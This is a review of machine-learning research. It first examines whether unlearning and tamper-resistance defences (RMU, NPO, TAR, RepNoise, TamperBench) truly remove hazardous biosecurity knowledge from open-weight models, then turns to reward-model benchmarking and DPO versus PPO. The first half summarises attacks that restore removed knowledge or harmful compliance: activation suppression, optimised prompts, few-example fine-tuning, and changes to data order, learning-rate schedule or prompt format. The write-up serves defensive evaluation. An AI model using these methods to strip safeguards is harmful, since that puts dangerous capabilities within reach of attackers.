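Li and colleagues introduced RMU together with the WMDP benchmark. RMU uses noise to scramble a model's representations of the forget set. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect on Zephyr 7B. Accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to random guessing, while the MMLU score fell by only one point.

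Li and colleagues had also reported that RMU withstood GCG and attempts to read answers off the model's internal activity. But their threat model includes only attackers without access to the weights, and they themselves reported that fine-tuning easily undoes RMU.

Łucki and colleagues went beyond that threat model by giving the attacker the weights. To see whether unlearning differs from ordinary refusal training, they ran the same kinds of attack on three protected versions of Zephyr 7B. Two were trained with unlearning methods, one with RMU and the other with NPO. The third was trained to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics using DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The scoring takes the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so refusals can't hide the model's knowledge.

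| Biosecurity accuracy | No protection | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from inner layers | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised text before the question | | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing weights linked to the protection | | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Suppressing patterns of internal activity | | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
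| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| *MMLU, no attack* | *58.1%* | *57.1%* | *52.1%* | *49.7%* |

Suppressing some of the RMU model's internal activity brought its accuracy back to 64.7% without any training, so RMU must have left the knowledge in the weights. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which leaves out the hazardous material, restored accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO. Ten such examples can't teach a model this much about biosecurity, so the models must already have had the knowledge.

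Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training. That fits RMU, which did worse than DPO against four of the five attacks. It fits NPO less well, because all five attacks recovered less knowledge from NPO than from DPO, and NPO also kept a higher MMLU score. Łucki and colleagues also see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO. The comparison between NPO and DPO is cleaner than either method's comparison with RMU, because they trained the NPO and DPO models on the same kind of data but used the released RMU model. They also designed the optimised text with RMU's noise in mind.

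A model can score high on WMDP after an attack without being a useful assistant. The texts that restored the most accuracy to the RMU model didn't necessarily restore its ability to hold a conversation.

Fine-tuning on the forget set is a poor test of removal, because the model may learn the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by splitting the facts that a model should have lost into two parts. They fine-tuned the model on one part and tested it on the other, which could not be guessed from the first. If accuracy on the second part returns, the information was still in the weights. For facts from pretraining, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning.

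Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when a model learned the facts in an extra round of fine-tuning instead of in pretraining. Models learn TOFU's facts this way, so a method that looks robust on TOFU may be less robust on facts learned in pretraining.

### Will fine-tuning bring it back?

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) was an attempt to make unlearning survive fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with an unlearning step similar to RMU and then train the model against simulated attacks. In each round they run a fine-tuning attack of up to 64 steps on the current weights $\theta$, check what the attacked model has recovered, and adjust $\theta$ so that the attack works less well. The full objective is

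$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first loss is low when the attacked model is still very uncertain about forget-set text, and the second is low when the unattacked model keeps its other abilities. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the two losses.

RepNoise, from *Representation Noising* (2024), pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. It targets harmful answers in general, not WMDP knowledge. The paper reports that a protected Llama 2 7B Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. It also reports that high learning rates break the defence, and that running the defence for more passes through the data leaves a model that is easy to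 attack.

The first version of the TAR paper reported tests against 28 fine-tuning attacks and resistance for up to 5,000 steps. The revised version uses 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 each for chemical security and cybersecurity, with 500 steps by default. The attacks differ in settings such as learning rate, optimiser, batch size and data. These are the revised results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with post-attack accuracy averaged over all attacks.

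| | Retained MMLU (biosecurity version) | Biosecurity, before attacks | Biosecurity, after | Chemical, after | Cyber, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| LLMU (another unlearning method) | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

TAR has a large lead over RMU after the attacks, but it also lost 11 more points on MMLU. A version of TAR with a smaller $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ is a closer match. It scored 62.5% on MMLU, and its biosecurity accuracy after the attacks was 39.9%, still 25 points below RMU's. On these measures, damage to the model doesn't explain most of TAR's lead.

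The average is a weak basis for a security claim, though. Suppose that 24 of 26 attacks leave accuracy at 30% and two restore it to 70%. The average is 33%, but anyone who tries either of those two recovers the knowledge. Something like this happened in the first version, where LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, largely broke TAR but accounted for only two of the 28 attacks.

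Tamirisa and colleagues also added attacks that had broken earlier versions of TAR to the test suite, and they included a short form of one of them in TAR's training. Accuracy after the full-length attack then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. That attack is no longer an unseen test, but it accounts for two of the 26 results in the average. The change also helped against other attacks, since the average over the other 24 results fell from about 44% to 36%.

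The mismatch is plainer in a smaller experiment on refusing harmful requests, which compared defenses built on different models. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on TAR, 74.5% on RepNoise and 78.3% on R2D2. But TAR started from Llama 3 8B, RepNoise from Llama 2 7B and R2D2 from Zephyr 7B. The only baselines that used TAR's starting model were the undefended model, at 72.5%, and a version with Circuit Breakers, at 84.8%. TAR therefore lowered the success rate by only 8.6 percentage points compared with the undefended model, and its score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

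### Rerunning the attacks on TAR and RepNoise

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran attacks on the two teams' released models and confirmed with both teams that their own implementations were correct. They tried to stay within the original threat models, which allow fine-tuning but not other ways of editing the weights.

| What changed | RepNoise | TAR (biosecurity) | Within the original threat model? |
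|---|---|---|---|
| Data order, with five random seeds | The worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model at two of three learning rates | The best run recovered over 60% accuracy for each of three attacks | Yes |
| A widely used training library | As harmful as the undefended model | Attacks succeeded more consistently | Yes |
| Learning-rate schedule | | Accuracy largely recovered every time | Yes, under the first version's claim |
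| Fine-tuning on data without the restricted content | 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers | Accuracy largely recovered | Yes for TAR, doubtful for RepNoise |
| Prompt format, no fine-tuning | | First release rose from about 25% to over 45% | No, but it tests the starting point |

RepNoise's original code fed the attack data to the model in one fixed order, and Qi and colleagues reproduced the published result with that order. Shuffling the data was enough to break the defence in some runs. The original TAR paper reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, at about 45%. Those numbers lie within the range of the five new runs, but they don't show the worst case. An attacker can repeat the fine-tuning and keep the best result, so the attacker's best result in five runs is a fair measure of security.

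RepNoise's original evaluation was also contaminated, since 75.3% of the test items appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. When Qi and colleagues repeated their attacks with separate datasets, the defended model still did no better than the undefended one. RepNoise's harmless-data result is more open to dispute, because its developers had said the defence may work only against data similar to its training data.

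All the TAR attacks in the rerun lasted 1,000 steps, which is well within the 5,000 steps of the first claim but twice the default in the revised paper. The changed schedule added no noticeable computation. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works mainly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, which ruins some attacks and leaves others unaffected. If so, TAR hinders particular training set-ups without removing what the model knows.

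### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed two of these problems and found their causes. A widely used software library had overridden their random seeds, so the tests used only data orders from TAR's training, and TAR had in effect been trained against the exact attacks used to test it. After fixing this, they also found that results varied at 1,000 steps, but they report that nearly all of their attacks still fail at 500 steps across several data orders. They now claim that TAR resists attacks for hundreds of steps rather than thousands. Their note doesn't discuss the changed learning-rate schedule.

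The prompt-format problem arose because the retain set contained a lot of forget-set material, so TAR had been training the model to keep some of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. After the developers cleaned the data and retrained the model, changing the prompt format no longer raised WMDP accuracy.

The cleaned version has a different weakness. It produces nonsense when asked "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on both releases than the original paper did.

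| | Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

The drop of about ten points on MMLU understates how much TAR damages the model's general ability. The other rows show that the model has nearly lost the ability to do school mathematics and complies with more harmful requests than before. MMLU only requires the model to pick a letter, while the other three tests require it to write an answer. This also weakens the earlier comparison with RMU, which matched the two methods on MMLU alone.

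A narrower version of the original claim may still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare it to a safe's rating, which might certify that an expert with common tools needs at least 15 minutes to break in. A developer could likewise certify that a model resists stated kinds of fine-tuning for a stated number of steps, if someone has searched thoroughly for attacks within those limits.

### TamperBench

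By 2026 there were dozens of such defences and no common way to test them. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, compared how four defence papers had measured safety and general ability. Only two of the four shared a measure, MMLU, which doesn't measure safety. They also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred for the best methods.

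TamperBench tests 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, against nine attacks. Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an ordinary user might, and six fine-tune it on harmful data in different ways. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights. For every pair of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result, measured by average StrongREJECT score.

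A configuration counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, the search can pick models that comply with every request but answer few questions correctly. For example, Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% under the most harmful unrestricted attack.

The 10% limit on MMLU-Pro loss is imprecise because Hossain and colleagues used only 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, a 10% loss is 4.5 points, and the 95% margin of error on 560 questions is about four points. Testing on the same questions before and after the attack should reduce that error, but some configurations probably still passed or failed by chance.

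At least one attack brought every model above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct did little better:

- CRL, which builds on Circuit Breakers, reached 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended model. It did help against fine-tuning on harmless data, where the average score was 0.26 instead of 0.35.
- TAR had a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before any attack, while CRL and the undefended model both scored about 45%.

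StrongREJECT gives a lower score to a model that complies badly than to one that complies well, so TAR's lower harmfulness may partly reflect worse answers. The same effect complicates comparisons between ordinary models. After tampering, instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 scored as more harmful than the base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers, not because they refused less. The order was reversed in the Qwen3 family. Qwen3 4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks and its base version averaged 0.84, a larger difference than most of the special defences achieved.

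Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. With four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD), average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models to below 10%, yet harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or higher.

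In this round, the attacks had 40 tuning runs each, while the defences used the default settings from their own papers. That is reasonable for a security test, where attackers can tune as long as they like, but it disadvantages a defence whose defaults suit another model. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning can make an ineffective defence work well against careless or modest attacks. On Qwen3 8B, it lowered Booster's harmfulness score under the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, however, no version of either defence scored below 0.82.

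TamperBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they retain dangerous knowledge, so its results neither confirm nor refute TAR's claim about WMDP knowledge. The results also don't cover models that never learned the dangerous material.

### Other kinds of test and defence

Measuring a model only before and after an attack does not show how quickly its protection fails. *TamperTest* tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and combines them into a single measure of tamper resistance. This would distinguish a defence that lasts 400 steps from one that fails after ten, even if both have failed by step 500.

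Other researchers doubt that fine-tuning should be the main test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires. The RMU results support this, since suppressing internal activity recovered slightly more accuracy than fine-tuning on five examples did.

A more direct way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to filter it from the pretraining data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does. This avoids the central failure of RMU, because an attacker can't recover knowledge the model never learned. The attacker can still teach the model that knowledge by fine-tuning it. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* ran to 10,000 steps, which a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates cost about $200. The post's author knew of no rigorous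 study of how the number of steps needed grows with model size. Comparing filtering with unlearning would require two models that differ only in their pretraining data, and pretraining a second model costs far more than running any of the attacks.

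## Reward models: method, base model or data?

Many research groups can afford to train a second reward model, unlike pretraining a second language model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model using the equivalent of eight hours on a machine with eight H100 graphics cards. Researchers can therefore change the training method, the base model or the data one at a time, but leaderboards mostly compare reward models that differ in all three.

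### Two training losses

Researchers usually start from a language model that can already chat and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on prompts $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

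The loss is 0.05 if the chosen response scores three points higher than the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores three points lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference, a single score has no meaning by itself. On RewardBench responses, the best model from Wang and colleagues gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

Regression uses ratings instead of pairs. Annotators rate each response, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and the model learns to predict the rating $s$:

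$$L_{\text{reg}}=\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2$$

A predicted helpfulness rating of 4 then means "perfectly helpful", but ratings can miss small differences between responses. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### What goes into a RewardBench score

RewardBench's four categories contain 2,985 pairs. Wang and colleagues average the accuracies of the four categories and leave out the older test sets, which RewardBench's own average includes at half weight. A "RewardBench score" can therefore mean either average. At an accuracy of about 93%, the margin of error is roughly ±1 point, though it is usually narrower for the difference between two models tested on the same pairs.

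In October 2024, the best model from Wang and colleagues led the leaderboard with 94.1, followed by a model from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) with 93.8. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings and about 7,000 preference pairs, while *Skywork-Reward* used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 80,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues copied the *Skywork-Reward* score from the leaderboard, which is safer than copying an attack success rate because the leaderboard tests every model on the same pairs. But the 0.3-point lead is no evidence for either training method, because the models also differ in size, base model and data.

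The Skywork model led by 11 to 19 points on the harder chat subsets labelled by GPT-4, but by at most 2.2 points on those labelled by humans. Its training data included 8,504 pairs labelled by GPT-4, so Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned GPT-4's preferences. The benchmark's labels may still be good. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) had people recheck 50 RewardBench tasks that strong reward models often got wrong, and the majority agreed with the benchmark's label on 98% of them.

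### Changing the base model

About half of the top 30 RewardBench entries in December 2024 were built on Llama 3.x models. To test that choice, Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same small dataset for all and tuning the learning rate for each. Replacing the Llama model with the best model of similar size raised the score by 3% to 14%. Judging by the full results, these are points of RewardBench score, not relative changes.

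| Llama model | Replacement | Regression score | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (1.2 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 2B (2.6 billion) | 67.8 → 78.0 | 55.6 → 69.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (3.2 billion) | Qwen2.5 3B (3.1 billion) | 77.7 → 80.8 | 56.9 → 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (8.0 billion) | Qwen2.5 7B (7.6 billion) | 83.2 → 86.5 | 68.7 → 76.1 |

The largest gain, 14.3 points, is partly due to model size, because the Gemma model has twice as many parameters as the Llama model it replaces. The other two rows are fairer comparisons because the replacement model is slightly smaller than the original, and they still show gains of 3 to 14 points.

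Gains from new training methods are often much smaller. Wang and colleagues gained 1.2 points by changing the Bradley–Terry loss and 0.4 by extrapolating the model's weights in a final step. Liu and colleagues tried eight losses on the same data and base model, and the best four were within 0.4 points of each other. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss came first, 0.1 points ahead of the runner-up.

This contrast somewhat understates the effect of the methods, because a model that already scores 92 has little room to improve. Going from 83.2 to 86.5 removes 20% of the errors, and the 1.2-point gain from the changed loss, from 91.5 to 92.7, removes 14%. Measured this way, a good method can matter nearly as much as a better base model. A 0.3-point lead on a leaderboard means only 5% fewer errors.

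Versions of a base model that share a name can produce very different scores. Ahrabian and colleagues got 72.9 with the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and 83.2 with the instruction-tuned version.

Some of a reward model's apparent skill is also present before reward training. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze each model and trained a small classifier to read qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness from its internal activity. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 75.2% on the easier version of the test, while two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 77.9% and 79.6%. Readers couldn't see how small that improvement is from a table that shows only reward models.

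### When the data change the ranking

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, the data and the settings. These are the best RewardBench 2 scores for three base models with two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork.

| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

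Llama beats Qwen by about six points with either dataset alone, but the two are practically tied with both, with Qwen half a point ahead. Researchers who tested base models on only one dataset could therefore confidently recommend Llama, although its advantage disappears with more data.

With Tulu 3 8B SFT and the Tulu data, tuning only the learning rate and the number of passes through the data moved the score from 49.8 to 63.5. This 13.7-point range is nearly as large as the biggest gain that Ahrabian and colleagues found from a new base model. The scores in the table are slightly optimistic because each is the best of several runs, chosen by their scores on the benchmark itself.

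Liu and colleagues also found that the data had a large effect. They trained the same two base models on an existing collection of about 700,000 pairs and on their own selection of 80,000. The smaller dataset raised the RewardBench score from 86.9 to 92.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 88.1 to 93.8 for Gemma 2 27B. On either dataset, the much larger Gemma model scored only about one point higher than the Llama model.

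### Bradley–Terry against regression on matched data

Before *HelpSteer2-Preference*, no public dataset allowed a fair test of the two losses. Existing datasets had either ratings or direct preferences, but not both, and converting one into the other loses information. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two responses to a prompt and then say which they preferred and how strongly. They trained every model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tried the same three learning rates for each method.

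| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry weighted by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether annotators found the chosen response slightly better, better or much better. Without this weighting, regression would have scored 1.5 points higher, mostly because the unweighted loss doesn't use the strength of annotators' preferences. With it, the gap is 0.3, and Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two approaches perform about equally well.

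The match isn't perfect. Bradley–Terry training excluded pairs without a clear preference and made one pass through the data, while regression made two. For each run, Wang and colleagues also tested four saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the best. Because they did this for every method, it distorts the ranking less than the scores. The five-quality model had a further advantage because they also searched for its weights on RewardBench, but it still scored lower than regression on helpfulness alone.

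The near-tie does not hold for small models. Ahrabian and colleagues used the same two kinds of annotation, and regression beat ordinary Bradley–Terry on 37 of 40 base models, with a margin of 14.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that the gap closes as models get stronger, which would fit the result at 70 billion parameters. Their scores don't clearly support this, since Falcon3 10B had the third-highest regression score but the largest gap, 28 points.

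Unstable training is a more likely explanation, because Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting with Bradley–Terry. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss can work on a model of that size. Liu and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 8B with far more pairs and reached 92.5, compared with 68.7 in the 40-model study.

A third option is to train a classifier that labels each response as chosen or rejected. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that classifiers generally beat Bradley–Terry on two datasets, with five random seeds per result. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, a loss of this kind came last, at 87.6. The two papers used different data and tests, so each result could be right in its own setting.

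### The Skywork contamination case

While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Most of these came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the prompts and reproduced them.

Liu and colleagues searched for shared sequences of at least seven words, removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained both models on the remaining 77,000 pairs. The table also includes the larger dataset from their earlier comparison.

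| Training data | Overlapping training prompts | RewardBench prompts affected | Llama 8B score | Gemma 27B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing collection, 700,000 pairs | 15,349 | 800 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork, original 80,000 pairs | 5,402 | 673 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Skywork, cleaned 77,000 pairs | 445 | 460 | 93.1 | 94.3 |

After overlapping prompts were removed from the training data, both scores rose by about half a point. They should have fallen if the overlap had produced the high scores. This cleaning removed over 90% of the overlapping training prompts, but two-thirds of the affected test prompts still had matches. When Liu and colleagues removed all the remaining matches in a further test, the scores barely changed.

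The overlap also doesn't explain Skywork's lead over the larger dataset, which overlapped with more of the benchmark's prompts but produced much lower scores. Contamination can explain a lead only if it raises the leader's score more than the baseline's, and finding overlap in the leader's training data doesn't show that it did.

The effect may be small partly because only the prompts overlapped. A reward model has to pick the better of two responses, and the training data contained different responses. That difference offers less protection in mathematics, where a prompt has the same correct answer whoever writes the response.

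The half-point increase doesn't show that cleaning improves reward models, either. Liu and colleagues suspect that the removed pairs expressed preferences that differ from RewardBench's, but they did not test this. They also used a validation set to decide when to stop retraining, while the original models had trained for two full passes. On RewardBench 2, which mostly uses previously unpublished prompts, Malik and colleagues measured scores of 75.8 for the original Gemma model and 75.3 for the one retrained on cleaned data. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

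Wang and colleagues had a milder overlap, of 42 prompts. Removing these prompts lowered the score of their best pre-extrapolation model from 93.7 to 93.3. The prompts make up about 1.4% of RewardBench, so accuracy on them would have had to fall by nearly 30 points to cause the whole drop. Ordinary variation between training runs probably caused most of it.

Even so, the drop is larger than the 0.3-point lead that put the model first. If extrapolation had again added 0.4 points, the cleaned model would have scored 93.7, behind the cleaned Skywork model's 94.3. Their order on the leaderboard would have reversed, but the differences are too small to show which model is better.

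### Generative reward models and their baselines

A generative reward model is a language model that reads the responses and writes a verdict, often with reasons. Wang and colleagues trained several on their annotators' written explanations. The full version scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and one trained to output only the better response scored 90.0. Both scored lower than the models that output a number, although all of them used the same base model and response pairs.

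A commercial chat model can also serve as a generative reward model without further training, but its accuracy depends on the instructions it is given. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how often reward models prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Claude 3.5 was right 68% of the time with one set of judging instructions and 59% with another, and GPT-4o mini was right 63% and 56% of the time. A paper that tests such a baseline with only one prompt could easily understate the baseline's accuracy by more than the improvement from the paper's own method.

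Malik and colleagues reduced this problem by testing two formats and reporting each model's better result. In one format, the model picks the best of four responses, and in the other it rates each response separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 on RewardBench 2, while a Skywork reward model with only eight billion parameters scored 84.1. On the mathematics questions, however, Gemini led by 89.8 to 77.6. Providers' safety filters may also have blocked some of the safety questions, which would lower the commercial models' scores for reasons unrelated to judgement.

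*Beyond Rubrics*, from June 2026, gives a judge written guidance called a skill. It runs judges with and without a skill on the same shuffled responses and averages three runs, so the baseline is measured rather than copied. But it develops the skills on cases set aside from RewardBench 2, the same benchmark it uses for testing. A comparison with another method is fair only if that method can use the same cases. Otherwise, part of the gain may come from fitting the skills to this benchmark. Setting those cases aside also leaves only 60 test questions on following precise instructions, so the margin of error on that subset is up to ±13 points.

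### Does a better score produce a better model?

Malik and colleagues tested reward models in both of their main uses, which are selecting the best of several responses and training a language model. They started from Tulu 3 8B SFT in both tests and used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO for the training.

For selection, RewardBench 2 generated 16 responses to each prompt and had each of 113 reward models pick the best. The reward models' scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with their average results on seven tasks, so the benchmark is a good guide for selection. For PPO, the paper used 17 reward models and tested the trained models on nine tasks, where the starting model scored 54.1.

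| Reward model's base and data | RewardBench 2 | Selection from 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, deliberately bad reward model | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

The Llama reward model scored highest of the 17 on RewardBench 2 and was the best at selecting responses, but PPO with it improved the model by only 0.4 points. The deliberately bad reward model did almost as well. The reward model with the highest PPO result scored 17 points lower than the Llama one on RewardBench 2.

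Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the model in training. Nine of the reasonably good reward models came from the Tulu family and had trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but they all produced results between 59.5 and 60.7. A better score made no visible difference within that group, though the benchmark did identify the really bad reward models. The warning about mismatched base models rests on three Llama reward models and one starting model, so it needs testing on other models.

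Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but training also needs the scores to be far enough apart. The relevant quantity is the variance of the reward over the responses that the model $\pi$ is likely to write:

$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

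where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward for the prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, with $V$ averaged over the training prompts.

Suppose a model writes two responses to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another, on the same overall scale, scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the responses correctly, so they are equally accurate. The variances of their scores are 0.0001 and 0.16, which differ by a factor of 1,600. If this held for every prompt and all else were equal, the minimum training time in the theorem would be about 12 times longer with the first reward model.

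Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a model arbitrarily more slowly than a very inaccurate one. The proof uses a simplified model with a separate parameter for every possible response, but their experiments on real models with up to eight billion parameters are consistent with it. The variance also depends on which model is being trained, because different models write different responses. This might explain why the Llama reward model failed.

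Accuracy still matters, since a reward model that scores responses far apart but in the wrong order trains the language model to give worse responses. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, the higher RewardBench score was followed by the better training result. PPO with their reward model, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench, raised Llama 3.1 70B Instruct from 55.7 to 58.6 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests. PPO with an older reward model, which scored 88.8, lowered it to 49.3.

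Frick and colleagues found the opposite among the top-scoring models, where higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which had led RewardBench, preferred the correct answer only 56% of the time in their test, compared with 61% for the eight-billion-parameter version. Liu and colleagues reached 96.8 on RewardBench with further data selection, but they held those models back because they couldn't tell whether the score reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark.

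Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the finished model. Training a new reward model from the language model they want to improve costs more, but it avoids the mismatch that made the highest-scoring reward model nearly useless for PPO.

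## Preference training: DPO, its variants and PPO under equal tuning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids a mismatch between the reward model and the model in training by doing without a separate reward model. Since 2023, papers have reached different conclusions about whether DPO beats PPO, and have claimed that dozens of variants beat DPO.

### How PPO and DPO work

Both methods usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers. In PPO, that model then writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a reward model gives the response a score $r(x,y)$. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, but a penalty keeps the model $\pi$ close to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

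$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty is the KL divergence, scaled by $\beta$. PPO is slow because the model must generate new responses throughout training.

DPO trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the best solution to the PPO objective satisfies $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+C(x)$, where $C$ depends only on the prompt. The model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every response. $C$ cancels out of the difference between two rewards in the Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves

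$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair and falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

### From DPO ahead to PPO ahead

The first comparison of DPO and PPO favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained the same SFT model to summarise Reddit posts with each method. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time.

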